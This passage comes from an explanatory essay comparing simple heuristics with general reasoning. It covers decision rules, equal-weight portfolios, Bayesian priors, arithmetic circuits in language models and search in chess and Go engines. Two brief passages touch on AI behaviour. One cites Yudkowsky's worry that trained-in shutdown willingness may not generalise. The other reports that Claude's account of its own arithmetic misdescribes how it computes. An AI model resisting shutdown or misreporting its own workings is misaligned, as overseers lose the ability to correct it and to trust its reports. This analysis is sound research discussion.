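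In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with other methods on 20 such prediction problems. The subjects included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates, with between 11 and 395 objects to compare and between 3 and 19 cues. The methods learned from one part of the data and then made predictions about the rest. The main rival was multiple regression, the standard statistical method, which gives every cue a weight and takes account of overlap between cues. Another was tallying, which just counts the cues on each side. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

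| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| First usable cue, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

The gaps are small, especially as guessing would score 50%. But regression had all the information that take-the-best used and more, so most experts had expected it to do clearly better. The last row shows that using few cues is not enough by itself, since the order of the cues made a difference of six percentage points.

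Take-the-best ranks each cue separately, although a cue may add little once a person has checked the ones above it. *Homo Heuristicus* describes a variant that allows for this by recalculating each cue's validity after every step. In a task of judging which of two German cities is larger, the extra calculation lowered accuracy on new cities to about the level of more complex methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton traced such differences to variance, using artificial data for which they knew the right answers. The overlap between cues is hard to estimate from few examples, and errors in that estimate made the variant less accurate.

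Other methods sometimes predict better than take-the-best. No weighted sum of cues can beat it when each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, but Gigerenzer and colleagues found this pattern in only four of the 20 problems. They also report that a Bayesian network, a much more demanding method that estimates the important links between cues, predicted slightly better on average.

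More data also tends to favour the flexible methods. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed the house-price problem and found that take-the-best beat regression after 20 training cases but lost to it after 100. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) reports a similar reversal in a large dataset on cars' fuel consumption, where a form of regression did best at every training size except the smallest. In the German cities problem, take-the-best stayed ahead of its rivals at every sample size, though the problem included only 83 cities, so no method could learn from very many.

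### Dividing money equally

Investors have a similar choice between a crude rule and a flexible method. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the best mix of assets from their expected returns, the variability of each return and the correlations between them. Investors must estimate these quantities from past prices. The crude alternative is to divide the money equally among the N available assets, which requires no estimates.

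DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared investing equal shares in every available asset with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. For the main results, they used each model to choose a portfolio from the previous 120 months of data, recorded its return in the following month, then moved forward a month and repeated this. They judged the portfolios mainly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal shares.

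An earlier draft by the same researchers, *1/N* (2006), shows how much the optimiser lost through bad estimates. On a set of American industrial sectors, an investor who knew the whole period's statistics in advance could have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38. Equal shares achieved 0.19, and the ordinary optimiser, which relied on past data, achieved 0.08.

The draft also gives a simple example of how a small estimation error can produce an absurd portfolio. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and they move almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if the investor estimates the first return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of their wealth into the first asset, funded by a 535% bet against the second. This happens because the optimiser treats the estimated difference in returns as real.

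DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic optimiser would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal shares with 25 American assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy won on every dataset, but this time more strategies beat equal shares on some of them. On one set of 24 portfolios, even the basic optimiser had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for equal shares. Equal shares are a good default for an investor who doesn't know which case applies, but they may be far from the best choice.

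### Was ignoring information really what helped?

Parpart and colleagues accept that crude rules can beat regression but dispute the explanation. They argue that the rules do well because they contain good assumptions about the world, and that throwing away data contributes nothing. Their evidence comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a reasoner starts with a prior, a set of assumptions about what is likely, and revises it as data comes in. The stronger the prior, the more data is needed to change it.

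Their first model, which concerns tallying, gives each cue a weight, as regression does, but its prior favours small weights and the direction of each cue is fixed in advance. If the prior is very weak, the data determine the weights and the model behaves much like regression. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero and their ratios approach one. Only the ratios matter when comparing two objects, because multiplying every weight by the same number never changes which object has the higher total. In the limit, every cue counts equally whatever the data, so the model becomes tallying.

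A second model does the same for take-the-best. Its prior suppresses what the data show about overlap between cues but leaves the value of each cue unchanged. The model is ordinary regression when it has no prior, and it makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best when the prior is infinitely strong and the decision rule follows the single strongest cue.

This puts the heuristics and regression at opposite ends of a scale, so Parpart and colleagues could also test points in between. They used the same 20 problems as Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein. A prior of intermediate strength did best on every problem in both models. In the first model, where regression didn't have to learn the direction of each cue, even the regression end of the scale beat tallying.

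The bus example shows why the middle is better. Suppose the commuter starts from the joint average for both routes and moves a fraction w of the way towards each route's separate average. Setting w to 0 gives the crude rule, and setting it to 1 gives the flexible one. If b² is the squared bias of the joint average and v is the extra variance of the separate ones, the best choice is

w = b² / (b² + v).

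With two journeys per route, b² is 4 and v is 9, so w should be about 0.31. Leaving out the noise in tomorrow's journey, the compromise has a squared error of 11.8, compared with 13 for the crude rule and 18 for the flexible one. With eighteen journeys per route, w should be 0.8, and the compromise again has the lowest error, at 1.8, compared with 5 for the crude rule and 2 for the flexible one. The crude rule beat the flexible one with only two journeys per route because it was closer to the right compromise. The commuter gained nothing more by discarding the difference between the routes.

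This is a convincing reply to the strong claim that ignoring information is itself an advantage, but it holds only if the prior suits the problem. The commuter must know how different the routes are to calculate w, and anyone who has to guess will lose some of the benefit. The portfolio results show that the loss can be large. Several of the optimising models in *1/N* were Bayesian. One of them pulled extreme estimates of returns towards a common value, but it did worse than equal shares on nearly every dataset because it still gave the estimates too much weight. A prior of intermediate strength would have done better, but the investor had no easy way to find it.

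Later work has clarified when equal shares are the right assumption. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, proved that equal shares approach the best possible Sharpe ratio as the number of assets grows, provided that a single common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks cancel out. They also found that mixing equal shares with an estimated portfolio beats equal shares alone when there are few assets relative to the length of the record, but not when there are many. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that, for an investor guarding against the worst case, equal shares become optimal as uncertainty about the returns becomes extreme.

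The Bayesian account partly supports both sides of the dispute about intelligence. It suggests that one general method with an adjustable prior can do everything that a collection of separate heuristics does, and often a little more. But the method works well only if its prior matches the regularities of the subject, and heuristics exploit those same regularities. Parpart and colleagues deliberately leave computational effort out of their analysis, but they acknowledge that the brain might use heuristics because the better intermediate methods take too much work.

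### Biases as a sensible use of limited effort

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose understanding human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources, and argue that this can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. On this approach, the right standard for a mind is the best trade-off between the quality of its decisions and the effort they take, so a mind could meet the standard and still make predictable mistakes.

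One example is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to whatever number they started from, even an irrelevant one. *Pause before action* describes a model by Lieder and colleagues in which a person adjusts an estimate in small steps, usually accepting a step if it leads to a more plausible value. With enough steps, the starting point would stop mattering. But *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, which presents a similar model, notes that anchoring appears when the process stops after only a few samples.

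Stopping early can make sense. Suppose someone starts at 20, would eventually settle on 60, and closes a tenth of the remaining gap with each step. The first step gains 4 points and the twentieth only about half a point. If every step takes the same effort, eventually the next one isn't worth taking, and the estimate stays below 60. The resulting error is a cognitive bias by the usual definition, but removing it by thinking longer would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth.

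This approach can be used to excuse almost any mistake, if the theorist assumes that avoiding it would have taken too much time or effort. The engineers and lawyers problem is hard to explain this way. Tversky and Kahneman's participants could use the proportions of engineers and lawyers but neglected them once they had a personality sketch, and it isn't obvious what effort that saved.

It is also unclear how minds would have acquired the best trade-offs. People can't work them out on every occasion, for the reason Todd and Gigerenzer gave, so defenders usually suppose that evolution or learning has done it in advance. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* presents proofs that working them out in advance is also intractable in general, as is evolving a well-adapted toolbox of heuristics. Evolution may still have found good solutions to the problems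 our ancestors met, but the survival of a human bias doesn't show that it is optimal.

### Patients who reason well but choose badly

If people need heuristics to make good decisions, someone who lost them but could still reason should decide poorly. The neurologist Antonio Damasio thought he had seen such patients. In 1985 he and Paul Eslinger described a man, known as EVR, who had lost parts of both frontal lobes in surgery to remove a brain tumour. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt, couldn't keep a job, and might spend hours comparing restaurants without choosing one.

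Damasio proposed that feelings learned from past experience normally mark options as good or bad before a person starts to deliberate. These feelings act as heuristics that leave only a few options to think about. On this account, patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes have lost these signals and have to reason through every option.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea in the 1990s with a card game. Players chose repeatedly from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card, but every ten cards included $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. The other two paid $50 a card, with $250 in penalties every ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the profitable decks, while the patients kept returning to the losing ones. In a 1997 study, healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, apparently before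 they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such reaction, and some chose badly even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this interpretation in 2004. They gave healthy people the same game but questioned them in much more detail as they played. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices. The earlier questions had apparently been too vague to detect this knowledge, so the game is weak evidence that unconscious feelings guided people before they understood how the game worked.

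The criticism doesn't explain why the patients chose badly. They may have had trouble changing their minds. The bad decks look better at first, because they pay more and the penalties come later. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties appeared early, and similar patients then did about as well as healthy players. If so, the patients had kept a simple rule, "choose the deck that has paid well", and lost the ability to drop it when it stopped working. That would make them almost the opposite of a general reasoner without heuristics. The cases do show that a high score on intelligence tests isn't enough for good decisions. But brain damage is much cruder than switching off one rule, and it is hard to say what these patients had lost.

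### What more computing power and data would change

For a problem of fixed size, enough computation removes the need for heuristics. Any computer can play perfect noughts and crosses by checking every possibility, and in 2007 researchers showed by calculation that perfect play in draughts on the standard 64-square board leads to a draw. But the work grows quickly as problems get larger. In the chess example, a computer a thousand times faster can look only about one move further ahead, and a player who has to move within a few seconds still needs some way to decide which lines to examine. Even a system with a great deal of computation has reason not to use it all on one decision, because computation has other uses.

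More data also makes crude rules less attractive. As observations accumulate, the variance of a flexible method falls, while the bias of a rigid rule does not change. That is why the commuter should eventually keep separate averages, and why regression overtook take-the-best on house prices. In some fields data are now almost unlimited. AlphaZero could generate as many chess games as it needed by playing against itself, because the rules of chess are known exactly and never change.

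Stock markets offer no such supply of data. Nobody can produce another 250 years of returns, and a record that long would mostly describe companies that no longer exist. Yuan and Zhou calculate that the history an optimiser needs to beat equal shares is proportional to the number of assets. The number of correlations to estimate grows faster, from 300 for 25 assets to 1,225 for 50. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) states that having more assets to choose from can only help in theory, but in practice it adds estimation errors that can make the results worse. A more capable AI would probably take on larger problems of this kind, so it might be just as short of data, relative to its task, as its predecessors were.

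A reasoner with limited time and data will continue to need some heuristics, but not necessarily any particular one. Stockfish, for example, no longer needs its hand-written rule about exposed kings, but it still relies on quick judgements to guide its search. Many human biases may depend on limits that computers don't share. When people judge whether someone drawn from a pool is an engineer, they often neglect the proportion of engineers in the pool. Multiplying by that proportion takes almost no computation, so limited computation wouldn't explain why an AI neglected it.

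## How language models do arithmetic: one procedure or many rules

Arithmetic is a good test of the two pictures because it has a well-known general procedure. A child who learns column addition needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and can then add numbers of any length. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares the general core to the "common coherent core of arithmetic". He thinks that if someone trained a system that had mastered arithmetic to answer 555 to 222 + 222, as a single exception, the exception would probably fail to hold on unfamiliar problems. He expects the same of exceptions that people try to train into a general reasoner, such as a willingness to be shut down.

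Researchers can look for such a core in real language models. They have mostly studied small open models, with around eight billion weights, using arithmetic on numbers below 1,000. These models are much weaker than the best current ones. The researchers also usually make them answer immediately, so the whole calculation has to happen in one pass through the layers.

### Small votes for 158

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. In their running example, 226 − 68, Llama3-8B processes each number as a single unit, so it has no separate digits to arrange in columns.

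To find out which parts of the network matter, the researchers first gave the model 226 − 68 but replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model's answer then moved away from 158 and towards 38, that component mattered. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carried the numbers and the minus sign to the last position. Neurons in the middle and later layers then produced the answer there.

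To check that they had found the important parts, Nikankin and colleagues fixed every other component at its average value. The remaining circuit scored 0.96 for faithfulness, on a scale where 1 matches the whole model's performance and 0 matches its performance with every component fixed at its average. About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for a high score. Roughly 45% of the neurons that mattered for each operation mattered only for that one.

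Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is very active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to digit patterns or to remainders, for example when the first number is even.

A simplified example with three neurons shows how such rules can combine to produce one answer. Suppose a range neuron adds one point to every number from 150 to 180, a remainder neuron adds one to every number that leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 10, and a digit-pattern neuron adds one to every three-digit number with a 5 in the middle. Only 158 gets all three points. The real network has far more neurons, which add different amounts, and each makes only a small difference. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, a description other researchers had already applied to a network that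 plays Othello.

The researchers used a program to compare the problems that activated each neuron with the problems that each type of rule should cover. For each operation, the program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one type. This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers chose the types after inspecting the neurons and accepted imperfect matches. Most of these neurons look like rules to people, but the labels may leave out some of what the neurons do.

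The ablations are stronger evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems covered by that type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got most of the covered problems right because other rules also promoted the same answers. In a second test, on Pythia-6.9B, they chose the neurons to switch off problem by problem. Switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the problem brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

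Nikankin and colleagues also examined why Llama3-8B sometimes fails. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, which suggests that the errors don't come from having too few rules. In the failed cases, the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller.

These results don't explain how a neuron can respond to answers between 150 and 180 before the model has computed the answer. A neuron adds up weighted inputs, so it can estimate a difference if earlier layers supply the sizes of the two numbers. Such a rule therefore involves some subtraction itself, and how well it works depends on how the network represents numbers.

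### Adding on a clock face

Some small networks add in a much tidier way. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 8 + 6 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that had learned only this task and worked out their method, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later named the "clock". The network places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and adds the two angles. It can do this without handling the angles directly, because a standard identity gives the position of the total from the positions of its parts:

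cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

This one method works for every pair of numbers. Zhong and colleagues also found that some small networks use a different procedure, nicknamed "pizza", which starts from the midpoint between the two positions. So training can produce more than one general method even on this simple task.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related structure in three ordinary language models, including two of the four that Nikankin and colleagues had studied. These models represent a number by its place on a line and on several circles, which together form a kind of helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 36 and 59, the model in effect turns each circle by the right amount:

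| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum, 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The largest circle alone could identify the answer if the network were perfectly precise. However, 95 and 96 are less than four degrees apart on that circle, but on opposite sides of the circle that repeats every two numbers. The small circles therefore help the model avoid near misses.

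Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing the internal state of the model GPT-J with an idealised version that had only nine coordinates. The idealised version raised the right answer's score by 7.2 units, compared with 8.3 for the real state. Layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the exact step that combines the two helices, and only suppose that it uses an identity like the one above. For whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix also preserved less of the useful information than a standard statistical summary of the model's state. They accept that the clock may be one of several methods that a model uses at once.

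Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, and a parallel path works out the last digit exactly. If the first path puts the answer in the nineties and the second gives a final 5, the answer must be 95. But Claude's explanation of how it got the answer describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it actually computes an answer.

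*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar division between estimating size and working out remainders. Models that learned addition from scratch relied only on the features for size and were less accurate. But an untrained model given the number representations from a pretrained one learned to add accurately. Part of the skill therefore comes from pretraining on ordinary text, which apparently supplies an inductive bias suited to arithmetic.

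### The same neurons for sums, months and code

A model with a general procedure for addition should use it wherever addition is needed. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* with questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and might have moved six places around it instead. It does the same for weekdays and hours.

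Feucht and colleagues traced much of this computation to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer cut it only to 86%. When the researchers copied the relevant internal state from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14.

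The same technique helped explain some of the model's mistakes. Llama often failed on questions like "twenty months after October", where the total is 30 (10 for October plus 20). In 63% of tests on months questions it had answered wrongly, the copied state contained the right total, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

The 28 neurons also show how the bag of heuristics and the clock can describe the same network. They form groups that correspond to circles of different sizes. Each neuron pushes in a fixed direction on its circle, with a strength that depends on the two numbers, and the pushes add up to an arrow that points to the position of the answer. Two of the neurons deal with whether the answer is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only those two, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring number that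 was odd when the answer was even, or the reverse. A researcher looking at one of these two neurons would see a narrow rule about odd and even numbers, but the whole set works as a clock. Feucht and colleagues studied this mechanism only for addition and in one model, so other models may work differently.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic problems written in symbols, in words and as Python code. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of one set of multiplications when they were written in symbols, 97% in code and 65% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues found a compact set of neurons that mattered in all three formats, and nearly all of these neurons followed heuristics of the kind Nikankin and colleagues had described. On average, only 31% of them followed exactly the same types of heuristic in every format, although the types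 overlapped considerably.

They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

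Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, rather than from separate circuits for each format. That is plausible, but the transplant may have copied the answer rather than repaired the calculation. The transplanted activity came from an attempt that had already solved the problem, and many of the shared neurons respond to the size or digits of the answer. The experiment does show that the model outputs its answers through largely the same neurons in each format.

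This sharing supports part of Yudkowsky's comparison. If training Llama to get one sum wrong changed the neurons it uses for all addition, its answers about dates might get worse too. But a network with thousands of separate rules might also be able to add a few for a single exception without affecting much else. None of these studies tried to train such an exception.

### Rules of thumb alongside exact calculation

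Finding heuristics in a model does not show that it lacks an exact method. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The exact method is to convert both to the same unit. A cruder method is to weigh which number is larger against which unit is larger. Here the two clues conflict, so whether this method gives the right answer depends on how much weight each clue gets.

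Models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were nearly equal. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, would prefer each answer. For nearly equal quantities, the true difference between them accounted for about 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while coarse versions of the two clues accounted for about 75%. Changing the parts of the model's internal state that represented the clues also changed its answers in the expected direction.

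This is good evidence of a heuristic, but Sasaki and colleagues caution that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. Their method compares how well different explanations fit, so it can't rule out that exact conversion contributes to some answers. They also examined answers from a related model that writes out its reasoning. It often converted the units correctly, sometimes in both directions, but for easy comparisons it might write only that one quantity was much larger. People do much the same, and it is a sensible way to save effort.

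### Numbers longer than the training examples

Column addition works for numbers of any length, while a collection of rules about particular ranges may stop working outside them, so testing on longer numbers is a natural way to tell the two apart. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) approaches this problem using a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57. Your past answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. What a learner does with larger numbers therefore depends on its inductive bias.

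Barman and colleagues trained several models on sums up to a certain length and then tested them on slightly longer ones. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
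| Qwen3-0.6B, with help aligning digits | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |

A child who could reliably add twenty-digit numbers would not fail on every sum with twenty-one or twenty-two digits. The ordinary models had clearly not learned a form of column addition that they could extend to longer numbers. But the third row shows that much of the difficulty was keeping track of which digit belonged in which column. The only help was labels for the digits' positions, with no instructions for adding or carrying. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to follow the procedure.

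Barman and colleagues also gave larger models an explicit rule for adding one digit at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right, but only 39% of sums with 35 digits. They interpret this as a failure to apply the rule reliably as the number of steps grows. But occasional slips would produce much of Qwen's decline. If the model had the same chance of error at every digit, 90% accuracy on five digits would imply an error rate of about 2% per digit, and accuracy on 35 digits would be about 48%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to zero, which is much worse than the same calculation would predict.

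When told to add five-digit numbers by a given rule, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of them. It may have added the numbers directly and written the steps badly, so a correct answer was weak evidence that it had used the rule.

### When many rules make one procedure

A general procedure can consist of narrow rules, so the contrast between one procedure and many rules is less sharp than it seems. Column addition depends on a memorised table of single-digit sums. A computer's adding circuit adds exactly, even though it consists of logic gates that cannot add on their own. Each gate follows a trivial rule, such as giving a 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

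Rules that each only raise the scores of some answers can together give an exact answer. Suppose one set of neurons raises the score of every number with the right remainder after division by 7, and two other sets do the same for 11 and 13. For 226 − 68, the remainders are 4, 4 and 2. Hundreds of numbers up to 1,000 have at least one of these remainders, but only 158 has all three, so it scores highest. Because 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001, this method would identify every whole number from 0 to 1,000 without error, as an algorithm would. It would fail completely outside that range, for example by confusing 1,001 with 0.

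We can't determine whether a network can do something general just by finding narrow rules in it. How the rules fit together matters more. Column addition works for longer numbers because it applies the same addition table and carrying rule in each column, passing any carry to the next. A network can repeat such steps only a limited number of times in a single pass, but it can keep going if it writes out its working.

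A model that writes out its steps can therefore follow an exact algorithm even if it performs each step with a collection of heuristics. Its reliability then depends on how often a step goes wrong and whether the model detects the error. If the model can run code, it only has to copy the numbers correctly into a line of code that adds them, and the computer calculates the sum exactly. The system then has a general procedure for arithmetic, although the network may still rely on heuristics to recognise which numbers to add.

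These descriptions are useful for different purposes. To predict whether a model will get 36 + 59 right, we can treat it as an adder and ignore the neurons. We may need the details of the rules to explain why it fails on a particular sum or to predict how it will behave with much longer numbers. Yudkowsky's common core could be real at the first level of description even if nobody could find a single component that contains it.

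### What ablation proves

The ablation results show that these networks depend on particular neurons. Removing the relevant heuristic neurons did much more harm than removing random heuristic neurons, a difference that general damage to the network does not explain well.

But a network can depend on heuristics that something else could replace. A conventional circuit of about 50 logic gates can add any two numbers up to 1,000 exactly, with far less computation than a language model uses. So the heuristics in Llama3-8B are essential in the limited sense that this model performs much worse without them. They don't meet the further requirement that no replacement works as well with a similar amount of computation, at least if the model may use a calculator. A replacement that works inside a language model's layers would be harder to build, and we can't learn from ablation how much harder.

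Switching off neurons in a finished model also can't show how further training would change it. The model might add new rules, or it might replace the old ones with a better procedure. Nikankin and colleagues found some evidence on this by examining saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of its training, when it could first do arithmetic well, to the end at step 143,000. Heuristics were already the main source of its accuracy at step 23,000. The model then gradually added more of the rules found in its final version, and the researchers saw no sign of a separate algorithm taking over. However, training on ordinary text puts little pressure on a model to perfect its mental arithmetic, and a model that trained on harder sums, or learned to write out its working, might have developed differently.

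## Search and learned judgement in game-playing systems

A program that plays chess or Go usually has two parts. A search procedure works out what could happen after each move, and an evaluation judges the resulting positions without looking any further. Search is more general, because the same procedure works in any game whose rules the program knows, while an evaluation depends on the regularities of one game. Researchers can separate these parts more neatly than those of a language model. They can run a program with and without search and measure the difference in Elo points.

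### Written and learned heuristics

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson*, based on 70 years of AI research, that "general methods that leverage computation" eventually work best. When researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, it helps at first, but progress then levels off and a system based on search and learning overtakes theirs as computation gets cheaper. Sutton's examples include speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where a program using deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

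Sutton's essay argues against knowledge that people write into a program, not against all heuristics. A heuristic that a network picks up from millions of games comes from learning, one of the two methods he recommends. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concludes that engineers should build only the methods that can discover this complexity. That complexity could well include learned heuristics.

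Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, relied on thousands of rules and heuristics written by strong players (DeepMind, 2018). Its search was exceptional, but it still needed a way to evaluate positions. AlphaZero and eventually Stockfish replaced such rules with learned networks. Sutton was right that programs should learn this knowledge, but they still needed it.

### Playing with and without search

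DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Given a position, its network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses the probabilities to choose which lines of play to explore, and the estimates to judge the positions it reaches. When choosing a move to play, the system favours those the search has explored most.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without this search. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055 Elo, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points lower would win about one game in 200,000.

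Search contributed a great deal, but it helps little when the network is poor. In an earlier training run, AlphaGo Zero started from a random network and used 1,600 rounds of search for every move. After three hours it was still greedily capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The search procedure was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the network.

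The network's skill, in turn, came from search. Search usually found much stronger moves than the network's own first choices, so training adjusted the network to predict the moves that search chose. The improved network then made the next round of search stronger. The 3,055 rating therefore measures judgement that the network acquired through a great deal of earlier search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of search a network can store in this way. They took 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which would have taken a single processor about 8,900 days. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. The network rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without examining the moves that could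 follow.

In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network achieved a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. But its rating against other programs was only 2,299. Programs may take more advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes, and they don't resign lost games as people often do. The network also sometimes moved aimlessly in winning positions, because it rated many moves as equally good and had no plan to follow. When it gave each of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them, so the player still used some search.

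They also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles:

| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network rates the position after each legal move | With 400 rounds of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added more than 400 points to the better of the two networks-only versions in each case. But Leela, using its evaluation to look just one move ahead, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with full search. Better learned judgement can evidently provide much of the benefit of search, though the programs also differ in other ways.

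These results show that a stored policy can replace much of the planning during a chess game. They don't show that the policy consists of heuristics, because the network might do some search itself while it processes a position.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network looks ahead even with the external search turned off. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, because simple heuristics would probably not solve them.

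In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a knight, the opponent has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the later rook move. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered the best move, then copied the network's internal values for the changed position into its processing of the original, one square at a time. The square where the rook would land was unusually important. Replacing its values in a middle layer reduced the odds of the right first move, on average, by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, leaving out the one they had altered and the one where the first move lands, the largest effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

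They also found a component that often carries information from the square where the later move lands back to the square where the first move lands. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, greatly reduced the odds of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could also predict the player's move after next from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy.

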